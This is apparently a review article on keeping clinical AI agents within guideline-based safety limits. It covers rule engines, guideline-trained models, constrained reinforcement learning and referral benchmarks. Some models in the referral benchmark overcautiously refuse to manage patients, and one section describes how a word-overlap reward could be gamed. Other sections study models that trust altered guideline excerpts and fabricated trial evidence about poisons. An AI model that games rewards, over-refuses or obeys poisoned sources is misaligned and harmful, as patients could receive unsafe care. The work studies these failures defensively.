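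The two HealthBench tests score open-ended answers against rubrics. On LLMEval-Med, both VerClin and retrieval gave usable answers in 191 of 211 cases. VerClin did slightly better on safety and ethics, and retrieval slightly better on medical reasoning. Giving GPT-5.2 the guidance produced the largest gain in the table, 23 points on HealthBench Professional. VerClin's formal matching and specialist review added another 4.5 points.

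These gains are hard to generalise because the guidance came from benchmark material, including HealthBench rubrics, rather than from guidelines that a hospital would use. Fan and colleagues say they excluded the test data. But in their analysis of the specialist review, they distinguish "case-authored" guidance from guidance written for other cases, which suggests that some of the guidance came from the test cases' own material. Retrieval used the same collection, so this affects VerClin's comparison with GPT-5.2 without guidance more than its comparison with retrieval.

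VerClin had another advantage over retrieval because its developers refined its rules and medical vocabulary using failures on the target benchmarks. They acknowledge that its scores therefore measure performance on benchmarks it was fitted to. Without these refinements, VerClin scored 69.45 on HealthBench Professional, about the same as retrieval. A test on new cases and ordinary guidelines would be needed to show that its formal matching helps.

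The benchmarks also don't test the pregnancy problem directly. None of the experiments replaced the four values with two, and a good rubric score doesn't show that VerClin respected every exclusion. On HealthBench Hard, its largest advantage was in completeness, but it did worse than retrieval at following the user's instructions. Fan and colleagues also say that nothing checks the final text. GPT-5.2 could therefore still recommend a drug that the program had excluded.

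### Would a stronger model need the rules?

The MedDEx experiments can't settle this, because all the models were small. Hao and colleagues tested much larger ones on LungCURE. Without any rules, Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, staged 61.5% of the Chinese cases exactly, about twice the share that MedDEx achieved with Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2 reached 36.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 25.0%. These results come from a random subset, apparently of about 96 cases, whereas the MedDEx team used all 1,000, so the comparison is only approximate.

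Larger models still benefited from rules, at least on some measures. LCAgent raised exact staging from 61.5% to 66.3% for Qwen3.5 and from 36.5% to 47.9% for GPT-5.2. With the stage supplied, drug precision in Chinese rose from 35.2% to 59.3% for Qwen3.5. In English, however, the similarity score between Qwen3.5's explanations of its treatment decisions and the clinicians' fell from 39.4 to 12.9. LCAgent also splits the work among several model calls, so the rules may not account for all of the gains or all of the loss.

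A larger model does not necessarily follow a written guideline better. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave models the full guideline text for each MEGA-CDP case, Qwen3-235B reached the right conclusion in 75.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 75.4%. GPT-5.4 managed only 63.1%, hardly more than Qwen3-8B's 60.9%. (These figures can't be compared with the MedDEx team's scores on the same benchmark, which were much higher even for a single call to Qwen3-8B.)

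The benchmark also measures whether a model follows the guideline's steps. An LLM judge rates how well each step in the model's answer matches each step in the reference. A program then finds the best way to line up the two sequences without changing their order, and averages the mismatch over the K pairs in that alignment:

cost = (1/K) Σ (1 − match)

A cost of 0% is perfect. GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost, 28.4%, while Qwen3-235B was more accurate but had a cost of 41.2%. A model can therefore reach the right conclusion by a different route, or follow most of the steps and still reach the wrong one. Extra reasoning didn't help here either. The "thinking" version of one Qwen model had the same accuracy as the ordinary version, 63.0%, but a higher cost, 50.2% compared with 34.3%.

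When the models had to ask the patient for each fact, accuracy fell sharply, to 45.4% for Claude and 23.7% for GPT-5.4. The simulated patient probably caused some of this fall, because it could answer only yes or no and had to invent a plausible answer when the case didn't contain one. Each case contains the facts for only one path, so an unexpected question could produce an invented fact that led to a different conclusion. A rule engine could always supply the next question on the path, but the MedDEx team did not test an interview.

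*Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (Zhou and Chen, 2026) has a language model answer one small question at a time, such as whether a cyst is under 10 centimetres, while a program follows the guideline's decision graph. On 347 written radiology cases, Jev, a fast model that scores fixed answers without writing out its reasoning, was 57.3% accurate alone and 90.8% accurate with the graph. But Jev alone was given only the case and the definitions of the possible answers, so the gain reflects access to the guideline as well as use of the graph.

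GPT-4o shows the graph's contribution more clearly because it was also tested with retrieved guideline text. It got 80.1% right with retrieval and 82.7% with the graph, a difference of nine cases. The graph improved accuracy on thyroid nodules but reduced it on ovarian masses. A model that can already use the guideline text may therefore gain little from a program that follows the steps for it. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and better models might gain even less or use the graph better.

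Reading errors remained in this system too. Jev made 15 errors on the thyroid cases. In 11 of them, it misread "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", which the guideline treats as a sign of higher risk, so the program followed the wrong branch even though it applied the rules correctly.

*Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Li, 2026) provides the best argument for leaving staging itself to a model. It trained GLM-4-Air, a 32-billion-parameter model, to stage lung cancer from imaging reports. On 100 reports held back from training, the model got T right in 92% of cases, N in 86% and M in 92%, compared with 87%, 70% and 78% for GPT-4o. These figures are far above those of MedDEx's calculator, but imaging reports are simpler than LungCURE's mixed records. The test reports also came from the same collection as the training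 reports, and some of the paper's authors work for the company that develops GLM.

The trained model also relied on rules. Its prompt contained detailed instructions for reading a report, such as which words count as evidence that a tumour has invaded nearby tissue. If a patient had neither of two suitable kinds of scan, the model had to record the lymph node category as "undetermined". The study therefore supports training a model to read reports, and a stage calculator could use the findings it extracts. Nobody has compared that combination with the trained model's own staging.

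The evidence favours a rule engine for decisions that the guideline states outright and whose inputs can be listed. The rule engine clearly beat small models given the same information, and it adds little overhead. It also makes errors easier to trace, because a clinician can check whether a wrong plan comes from the extracted facts, the calculated stage, the chosen scenario or the final text. The model is more useful where the guideline leaves a choice open or the record contains something the rules don't cover.

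The MedDEx team used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the rules but didn't test either as the decision-maker, so it is unknown whether the engine would still improve accuracy with the best current models. Giving one of them the same patient state as the engine would test this directly. In the meantime, developers would probably gain more from reading records more accurately, since a misread metastasis can mislead a strong model as well as a rule engine.

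## Can training make an agent stay within safety limits?

Developers can train a model to follow a guideline instead of keeping the guideline in a separate rule engine. Training makes models follow guidelines more often, but in the published experiments they still break important rules in many cases.

### Training cases that mark themselves

*MedGuideX* generates training cases from guidelines. Its team started with 37,970 guideline documents and kept 841 from US sources. A language model extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations, 3,796 of which were usable, and turned each usable one into a decision tree. The team ended up with 2,793 working Python functions. Each function takes facts about a patient and returns what the guideline recommends, so it can supply the correct answer for any number of invented cases.

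Suppose a function for tramadol dosing returns "lower dose" if the patient is 65 or older and has a creatinine clearance below 30. To create a factual training case, a program picks values, such as an age of 73 and a clearance of 20, and runs the function on them. A language model then writes an explanation that follows the function's steps.

A counterfactual training case hides one fact and changes another. The model might learn that the clearance is 20 and the recommendation is "lower dose", but not how old the patient is. It has to work out what the guideline would recommend if the clearance were 52:

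1. **Abduction:** infer the hidden fact. The patient must be at least 65, or the function would not have returned "lower dose".
2. **Intervention:** change the clearance from 20 to 52 and keep everything else the same.
3. **Prediction:** apply the rule again, which no longer calls for a lower dose.

Pearl uses the same three steps for counterfactuals, but here they apply to the guideline rather than the patient's body. They give the guideline's recommendation for a slightly different patient, not the outcome this patient would have had under another treatment. The training can therefore make the agent follow the guideline more closely, but the agent's recommendations are only as causally valid as the guideline's.

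The counterfactual cases also leave a shortcut. The team generated 7,993 of them and discarded the 788 in which the change made no difference to the recommendation. If a guideline has only two possible outcomes, a model can solve every remaining case by choosing the other one. Suppose the clearance falls from 52 to 20 and the original recommendation was not to lower the dose. The hidden age could then be anything, so the facts don't determine the answer, but a model that has learned that the answer always changes will still get it right. Such a model might also change its recommendation when an irrelevant fact changes. (Turk's Causal Sensitivity Score would have a similar gap as a training reward, because it covers only edits that should change the recommendation.)

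The answers may also be wrong. A language model checked the decision trees against the guidelines, and the paper reports no clinician review of the trees. In the studies described earlier, experts found that 54.8% of the machine-translated rules for lung cancer and 80.1% of those for the diabetes drugs were correct. A hospital can correct a faulty rule in a rule engine, but a model that has learned the rule needs further training.

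### What did MedGuideX gain?

The team first trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce a balanced mixture of factual and counterfactual examples. They then used a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answered each case 24 times, and a program gave each answer 1 point if it was correct, 0 if it was wrong, and −1 if it was in the wrong format. GRPO makes answers that score above the average for that case more likely and those that score below it less likely. The team trained the final model on only factual cases at this stage because they gave better results than counterfactual ones.

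The table shows average accuracy on four medical benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added training | 53.3% |
| Guideline passages in the prompt | 54.1% |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 54.1% |
| Decision tree written for each case (CPGPrompt) | 40.2% |
| Training on the raw guideline text | 48.5% |
| MedGuideX with an extra reward from an LLM judge | 56.2% |
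| MedGuideX | 58.8% |

The model got worse when trained on the guidelines' text but improved when trained on cases generated from the same kind of text, so a model can evidently learn to reproduce a guideline's sentences without learning to apply them.

However, none of the four benchmarks tests whether the model follows the rules it learned. Three ask for a diagnosis, and the fourth consists of medical exam questions. The team did not hold back any guidelines to see whether the model could apply rules absent from its training, and none of the benchmarks uses counterfactual pairs. The result is good evidence that the training improves medical question answering, but not that the model now follows the 2,793 rules. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) has a more suitable design because it divides its guidelines into a training set and a test set.

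The size of the gain is also a little uncertain. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points on case reports and 6.9 on exam questions, but by only 3.6 on hospital cases of abdominal pain and 3.0 on emergency visits. The team chose the final version of the model by its validation results on the first two, which may explain part of the difference. They switched off Qwen's "thinking" mode, so the gain might be smaller for a model that can reason at length before it answers.

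Two physicians compared MedGuideX's explanations with GPT-5's in 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred MedGuideX in 93 judgments and GPT-5 in 28, with 39 ties. MedGuideX's lead was clearest on completeness (36 to 3), and the two models were about level on clarity (17 to 16). MedGuideX's explanations are much longer than GPT-5's in the paper's printed examples, so length may account for some of its lead on completeness.

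The version with an LLM judge is the most relevant to safety limits. It started from the same partly trained model and kept the reward for correct answers, but added a reward from the judge for reasoning that agreed with a retrieved guideline. Accuracy was 2.6 points lower than without the judge. The paper attributes this to the lack of executable functions in that version, but those functions had produced the correct answers for both versions. It seems more likely that the judge's reward made the model less likely to give the right answers.

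### Following the steps and getting the answer right

Other experiments show the same conflict more clearly. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) trained Qwen3-14B mainly on MedGUIDE, one of the benchmarks used to test MedDEx. They measured how accurate its answers were and how well its reasoning followed the guideline.

| Training | Weighted accuracy | Guideline adherence |
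|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Example answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Example answers, then rewards for correct answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Example answers and guideline steps | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Example answers and steps, then rewards for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

When the team added guideline steps to the examples, adherence rose by 18 points and accuracy fell by 14. They give two reasons why adherence and accuracy can conflict. First, a guideline's steps may not end at the answer to the question. They may end at a test, for example, when the question asks for a treatment. Second, several sequences of steps may be valid for the same patient, so a model that has to copy one of them loses marks for following another.

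GUIDER, their own method, is meant to solve both problems. During training, the model writes four possible sequences of steps for each case, and a program gives more weight to those that cover more of the guideline's reference steps. It then compares them with the steps in the model's actual response. The reward is

R = correct + 0.2 × correct × agreement

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the reasoning follows the guideline. A right answer earns 1 point even if the reasoning ignores the guideline, so adherence is a soft constraint that only adds a bonus.

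The measure of agreement is a crude count of the words that two sequences share, excluding common words and anything of one or two characters. This removes two-digit numbers, so "creatinine clearance below 30" and "creatinine clearance below 60" count as identical. A model could therefore earn the full bonus with a threshold that would be dangerous for the patient, provided its final answer was right. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge the opposite problem, that the measure can fail to match steps that have the same meaning but different wording.

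GUIDER also did better than answer-only training on three other benchmarks, but by less where the guidelines were probably less familiar. It scored 22.3 out of 50 on AMEGA-LLM, compared with 20.5 for the best answer-only training, and 1.90 out of 5 on RealMedQA, compared with 1.81. The largest gain was on CancerGUIDE, from 1.75 to 2.40 out of 5. But *CancerGUIDE* tests 121 lung cancer cases against guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and *MedGUIDE* draws its decision trees from the same organisation, so the model's training may have included some of these rules.

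### Why is a penalty weaker than a limit?

Like GUIDER's bonus, a penalty for violations is only a soft constraint. Suppose developers use one to choose between two policies, where a policy is the agent's way of choosing actions:

| | Accuracy | Violations | Score with penalty weight 0.5 | Within a limit of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55 | No |
| Policy B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475 | Yes |

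The penalty favours A, which breaks a safety rule for 30% of patients. A limit of 0.10 on violations allows only B.

A larger penalty would also lead to B. The two scores are equal when 0.70 − 0.30λ = 0.50 − 0.05λ, which gives a weight λ of 0.8, and B scores higher at any weight above that. But the right weight depends on how accurate the policies are. If engineers raise A's accuracy to 0.80 without making it any safer, B scores higher only when the weight is above 1.2. Weights between 0.8 and 1.2 would then lead to A, the dangerous policy, whereas the limit of 0.10 would still exclude it.

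Developers can state a limit in terms a hospital understands, such as "no more than one missed referral in 100". They can't easily judge whether a penalty weight of 0.8 or 1.2 is safe, because the number only has meaning within its scoring system.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step, the agent is in a state s, chooses an action a according to its policy π, and receives a reward. It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For a medical agent, the state could be everything it has learned about the patient so far, and an action could be ordering a test.

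A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. The aim is to find the policy that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ ε

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a consultation, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and ε is the limit. If every violation costs 1, J_C is the average number of violations per consultation. With several costs, each one has to stay below its own limit.

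It is hard to train a language model under such a condition directly. The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a penalty whose weight changes during training:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − ε)

Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current weight λ, and then adjusts the weight according to the violations it observes, Ĉ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ − ε))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while violations are above the limit and falls while they are below it.

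In the example of A and B, suppose the limit is 0.10, η is 1 and the starting weight is 0.5. The method first selects A, whose violations are 0.20 above the limit, so the weight rises to 0.7. It selects A again, and the weight rises to 0.9. It then selects B, whose violations are 0.05 below the limit, so the weight falls to 0.85 and then to 0.80, where the two policies tie. After that, the weight stays around 0.8, the value calculated above, which the method finds with the developers setting only the limit.

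However, the limit holds only if training succeeds. The method never forbids an action, so a language model that can't learn a policy within the limit will keep exceeding it.

### When should a general practitioner refer the patient?

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to test agents in general practice. It has 2,428 cases based on real visits, and two senior physicians approved all of them. In some cases, the general practitioner should diagnose and treat the patient, and in the others the patient needs a specialist or an emergency department. The agent has six actions: ask a question, examine the patient, order a test, diagnose, treat and refer. A language model plays the patient, who may be impatient, forgetful or confused. Each consultation has at most ten turns.

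The models were less accurate when they had more actions to choose from. At first they could only diagnose and treat, and they were given the information they would otherwise have had to request. As they gained the other four actions, their diagnostic accuracy fell by up to 21 points. The largest average drop, 7.0 points, came when they had to choose which tests to order.

The main evaluation covered 16 models on 485 cases, of which 201 needed a referral and 284 did not. The table shows five of the models.

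| Model | Correct diagnosis | Missed a required referral | Failed to manage a patient who needed no referral | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 47.8% | 41.5% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 51.2% | 38.4% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% | 41.2% |

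Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy of the 16 models but missed two-thirds of the required referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed far fewer, but it failed to manage 71.8% of the patients it should have kept. Chen, Liu and colleagues call models like Claude Opus 4.7 overconfident and models like Kimi K2.6 overcautious.

The models barely distinguished patients who needed a referral from those who didn't. Opus referred 32.8% of the patients who needed one and 27.8% of the rest. An agent that never referred anyone would make the right choice for 284 of the 485 patients (58.6%), and only Sonnet did better. Telling a model to be more cautious would therefore mostly replace missed referrals with unnecessary ones.

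The test may make the models look worse than they are. Once an agent gives a diagnosis, it can only treat. A doctor who suspects rectal cancer would name it and then refer the patient, but an agent that names it first can no longer refer. The instructions explain this rule, but some missed referrals may come from diagnosing too early. The correct choices also reflect the referral habits of one healthcare institution. Some of Kimi's failures may be consultations that ran out of turns, since it used 8.7 of its ten turns on average.

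### Did constrained training make the agent safer?

The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B on these consultations in two ways. Ordinary GRPO combined everything into one reward. Constrained GRPO (C-GRPO) used the Lagrangian method with two costs, one for ending the consultation with the wrong choice and one for the price of the tests. For each attempt, it calculates

advantage = Z_R − λ₁ Z_safety − λ₂ Z_tests

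Each Z is the attempt's reward or cost relative to the other attempts at the same case, measured in standard deviations. This puts the three quantities on the same scale, so a reward can't outweigh a cost just because its raw values are larger.

| | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Treatment score | 18.4% | 20.0% | 20.5% |
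| Missed a required referral | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Failed to manage a patient who needed no referral | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Right choice overall | 47.4% | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| Average cost of tests | $445 | $438 | $435 |

C-GRPO did better than ordinary GRPO on every measure, but its safety advantage, about three fewer missed referrals among 201 patients, could easily be chance. Its gain over the untrained model is also doubtful. The untrained model's two error rates imply that it made the right choice in 50.5% of cases, not the published 47.4%, so the improvement may be only half a percentage point.

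The trained model also exceeded both of its limits. The safety limit allowed no wrong choices, but the model chose wrongly about half the time. The limit on tests corresponded to $100 per consultation, and the model spent more than four times that. Chen, Liu and colleagues say that the method gives no formal guarantee and that the result is far from clinically acceptable.

The way the team set the limits helps explain this. With a safety limit of zero, any violation raises the penalty weight and nothing can lower it. A large weight made training unstable, so they capped it at 6. With so many violations, the weight seems likely to have reached the cap. The rest of training would then have used a fixed penalty, which the Lagrangian method was supposed to improve on.

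The model also had few good examples to learn from. GRPO compares attempts at the same case, so if every attempt misses the referral, they all receive the same safety penalty and the model learns nothing about referring. Before training, it missed 89.6% of required referrals. If it was equally likely to miss each one, a group of eight attempts would contain no referral about 42% of the time (0.896⁸). Bhatt and Zitnik faced a similar problem, so they taught their model guideline steps during reinforcement learning instead of waiting for it to discover them. C-GRPO might likewise do better if the model first saw examples of correct referrals, or if the team started with a stronger model.

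### The limit that did hold

One rule in GPAgentBench-2K worked without any training. An agent must not treat a patient before making a diagnosis, and the test enforced this itself by blocking invalid steps, both in training and in the evaluation. This is called action masking. If m(s, a) is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for the rest, the masked policy is

πₘ(a | s) = m(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ m(s, b) π(b | s)

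where the sum runs over all actions b. For example, a model might give "treat" a probability of 50%, "ask" 30% and "refer" 20%. If treatment is not yet allowed, the mask sets it to zero and rescales the others to 60% and 40%.

The mask is a hard constraint, so the results don't show whether the models would keep to the proper order without it, and Chen, Liu and colleagues don't claim to show this.

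A mask could enforce some referrals too. In one of the paper's cases, a patient has blood in the stool, and an examination reveals an irregular mass in the rectum. The untrained model diagnosed cancer and treated it locally, while the trained model referred the patient. If a program removed "treat" from the available actions as soon as the examination result appeared in the patient state, even the untrained model could not treat the cancer locally. But someone has to write such rules in advance, and many referrals depend on a judgement that can't be based on a single finding.

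### What does an average limit promise one patient?

Even if training had met a limit such as 0.10, the limit would apply only to the average across patients. Suppose an agent sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have severe kidney disease. It breaks a dosing rule for 2% of the other 900 and for 80% of those with kidney disease. That makes 18 + 80 = 98 violations, or 9.8%, so the agent is within its limit even though a patient with severe kidney disease has an 80% chance of getting an unsafe dose.

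An average limit can even encourage such a result. Policy B in the earlier example breaks the rule for 5% of patients, which is below the 10% limit. If the agent may switch between policies at random, it can use A for a fifth of patients and B for the rest. Violations then average exactly 10%, and accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.54. This is the most accurate mix of the two policies that meets the limit, but it exposes one patient in five to a policy that the limit was meant to exclude.

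Separate limits for separate groups would prevent the failure in the kidney example, but developers have to know in advance which groups need protection and have enough cases of each to measure violations. Developers also need separate costs for different kinds of harm. The safety cost in GPAgentBench-2K is 1 for any wrong choice, so a missed cancer counts the same as an unnecessary referral to a specialist. An agent could meet a limit on that cost by avoiding many unnecessary referrals while still missing dangerous cases.

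A limit of zero is the exception, because costs can't be negative and so average zero only if there are no violations. A policy that met this limit would protect every patient of the kind it was trained on. C-GRPO was meant to meet it but came nowhere near. When a program can check a rule, a developer who wants this protection would do better to block the forbidden action in each state than to train the model to avoid it. Training is more useful for judgements that can't be written as rules, such as whether unclear symptoms need a specialist, though for these it can currently limit only the average cost of violations.

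## What if the guideline or evidence behind a constraint is wrong?

A constraint reproduces any errors in its source. If a guideline contains the wrong dose, a rule engine enforces that dose for every patient, and a model trained to follow the guideline repeats it.

Take the rule that patients whose kidney function is below a threshold should not receive a standard dose of digoxin. It can go wrong in four ways even if the software works perfectly:

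- **Altered text:** someone has changed the threshold in the hospital's copy.
- **False evidence:** the research behind the threshold is mistaken or invented.
- **Outdated guidance:** the committee has since published a different threshold.
- **Poor fit:** the threshold suits most patients but not this one.

A comparison with the publisher's copy would reveal the altered text but none of the other faults, so each needs its own remedy.

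### Can a model spot an altered guideline?

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 fictional hospital cases, each with a question that a guideline answers. One physician reviewed every case, and a second checked a fifth of them. For each case, each of 21 models received a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one change, in random order, and had to choose the more trustworthy one. The models picked the altered excerpt in 40.6% of the 10,500 choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

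They did worst on the changes most likely to harm patients.

| Change to the excerpt | Models chose the altered version |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Contraindication removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Marked as an archived version | 11.9% |

These rates are approximate. The published counts for all the kinds of change add up to 12,002 choices, more than the study made.

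The order of the excerpts had a larger effect than their content. Models chose correctly in 82.3% of cases when the genuine excerpt came first, but in only 36.7% when the altered one did. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the stated reason was that the two excerpts were equivalent. Even the best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose correctly less than half the time when the alteration was a missing warning or a changed dose.

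The task was somewhat artificial because the models had to choose one excerpt and could not look up the original. But a working agent may have only one copy of the guideline, and a missing warning is even harder to notice without a second version to compare.

An ordinary program can do this job better by calculating a short fingerprint of the file, called a checksum, and comparing it with one from the publisher. Changing a single digit changes the fingerprint. A hospital can protect its reviewed rules in the same way. The check shows only that the text is unaltered, so it can't catch errors in the original.

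### Trial reports about toasters and poisons

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested what models do with false evidence. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with a treatment than with a comparison, and comes with reports of the relevant trials. A language model replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports but left the results unchanged. The replacement was one of four kinds:

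- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real medical treatment, usually for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas

This produced 809 altered items. Nine models answered "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain", and an answer counted as following the evidence if it matched the experts' conclusion about the original treatment.

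With the trial reports attached, the models followed the evidence about as often for the replacements as for the real treatments. In a side analysis about long documents, they followed it 40% to 60% of the time across the categories. They didn't necessarily resist the evidence in the remaining cases, since they also misread trials of real treatments. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses gave no sign that anything was odd, and a check of 1,600 responses found no refusals.

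Without the reports, the models were more often uncertain about the replacements, so they had some relevant knowledge that the reports overrode. The team traced this override in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to distinguish treatments from everyday objects. The classifier consistently identified "toaster" as a treatment after about six mentions in the altered reports, but not when the word was inserted into random sentences from medical trials.

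Warnings helped only a little. Telling the models to be sceptical raised the share of "uncertain" answers for replaced treatments, but the increase over the original treatments was less than 13 percentage points for every model. Flagging the suspicious evidence in the prompt also made little difference, though the team tried this on only two small models.

The results partly reflect the wording of the questions, many of which ask what "these studies" show, so a model that answers "higher" may be summarising the reports rather than endorsing the treatment. But wording can't explain everything, because GPT-5-mini, when given no reports, answered that the nerve agent sarin improved patients' health as much as support for managing their own illness did, and described trial findings it had not been given. The models tested are also well behind today's best, which might do better.

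### Should an agent follow its sources or refuse?

Mo and colleagues leave open where the boundary between faithfulness and safety should lie.

Developers supply sources to correct what a model learned in training, which is a strong reason for the model to follow them. A model that relied on its training instead might keep restricting protein after hepatic encephalopathy, as Qwen did even with the new guideline in its prompt. Some real treatments also sound absurd. Doctors use arsenic trioxide against one form of leukaemia, and British doctors prescribe heroin, under the name diamorphine, for severe pain. A made-up word in MedCounterFact looks just like the name of a new drug, so it is reasonable for a model to follow the trial in that case. Readers can also check a faithful answer against its sources, which is much harder if the model overrules documents whenever they seem implausible.

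The case for refusing to prescribe a poison is that a document recommending it is far more likely to be false than the poison is to help. A doctor who read that mustard gas protects babies from HIV would doubt the report rather than change the treatment. A mistaken prescription could also kill the patient, whereas a mistaken refusal usually causes only a delay.

Bayes' rule shows how much plausibility matters. Suppose trials report a benefit for 80% of treatments that work and, wrongly, for 5% of those that don't. If one in five new drugs works, the chance that a drug with one positive trial works is

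0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80%

If only one in 10,000 poisons works as a treatment, the same report puts the chance that a given poison works at just 0.16%. Good evidence can still establish that an unlikely treatment works. Four independent positive trials would raise the chance to about 87%, although four copies of one invented trial would not raise it at all.

An agent should therefore demand more evidence for a less plausible claim. It should also separate reporting evidence from acting on it. It can accurately report the trials' claimed results, point out that the substance is a known poison, and keep any order blocked until a clinician has examined the evidence.

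### Attaching dates to rules

Guidance can also become wrong when the recommendation changes. NICE published new guidance on drugs for type 2 diabetes on 18 February 2026 (*Major changes to type 2 diabetes treatment could save thousands of lives*). The 2015 guideline started treatment with metformin alone (TM Magazine). The 2022 update added early SGLT2 inhibitors for higher-risk groups, such as people with heart failure (Diabetes on the Net). The 2026 version recommends starting most people on both metformin and an SGLT2 inhibitor. Brown and Diggle, in *The NICE NG28 type 2 diabetes guideline*, add that people with cardiovascular disease caused by narrowed arteries should also get semaglutide.

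A rule that offered only metformin to a newly diagnosed patient without other diseases therefore became outdated on 18 February, even though nobody had changed the software.

To prevent this, each rule needs an identifier, its source, a start date, an end date and a link to the rule that replaces it. For a decision at time t, the engine uses only rules for which

start ≤ t < end

The record should also show when the hospital installed each version. If an agent recommended metformin alone on 1 March and the hospital installed the new diabetes rule on 10 March, the dates would show that the hospital had updated late, not that the agent had misapplied its rule.

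Each recommendation needs its own date because parts of a guideline can change at different times. NICE's *Update information* records that in August 2022 the diabetes guideline gained a recommendation, marked [2022], about adults who start an SGLT2 inhibitor before they are 40. Another change is marked [2015] although NICE made it without reviewing the evidence, so a recent label doesn't always mean that the committee has looked at recent studies. A careful record would give the date of the last evidence review separately. NICE also lists the documents that a guideline replaces, so a program can find and retire the old rules.

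When a hospital updates a treatment rule, it also has to update the related safety rules. TM Magazine warns that SGLT2 inhibitors carry a higher risk of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in people on low-carbohydrate or ketogenic diets. If a hospital adopted the newer guidance without adding a check on diet, it could expose more patients to that risk.

### Can models keep track of versions themselves?

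Models are not reliable enough to replace such records. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about real changes between guideline versions. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation in 70.7% of its answers and the outdated one in 15.1%. Llama 3.1 8B chose the outdated one in 25.3%. Language models extracted the changes and wrote the questions, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

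Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the date a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because older guidance appears in more of the training text. Models may therefore have poorly learned even recommendations published before that date. In the study of blood thinners, asking models whether they knew the latest edition didn't prevent errors.

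When a question named an older guideline and its year, the models were about a quarter to a half as accurate as they were on current guidance. This matters when an agent reviews past treatment, since a doctor who followed the 2018 rules did not make a mistake just because they later changed.

One search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 points, while another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the agent retrieved the right guideline along with other documents, and probably went wrong because the documents conflicted. Explicitly labeling outdated guidance may help more, since the models in Omar and colleagues' study rarely chose an excerpt marked as archived.

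*SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks answers against the newest American Society of Clinical Oncology cancer guidelines it holds. A language model flags outdated claims, and the system discards any flag that doesn't quote the newer passage replacing the claim. This prevents false alarms based on the model's memory. But if a new edition drops a recommendation, there may be no passage to quote, so the system could miss the change. A list of retired recommendations would catch it.

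The test results don't yet show that the version check works. On questions that mention an outdated standard next to the current one, SentryLine with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fully correct answers 59.3% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Gemini without any guidelines. With DeepSeek-R1, SentryLine scored 50.9%, below the 62.0% for a simple keyword search. Its gain was larger on questions that require several steps of clinical reasoning, where it scored 77.1% compared with 35.4% for Gemini alone, but better retrieval could explain that gain.

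### When should a clinician depart from a guideline?

Even a current, well-supported guideline can be wrong for a patient. NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2026) states that its recommendations are not mandatory and that professionals should weigh them alongside the patient's needs, preferences and values. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* gives the example of aspirin, which patients with a heart attack should normally get unless they are allergic to it. *From exception to insight* describes further exceptions for patients who decline a procedure, arrive too late for it, or have other diseases that make the standard treatment unsuitable. Guidelines can also conflict, so that following one means departing from another.

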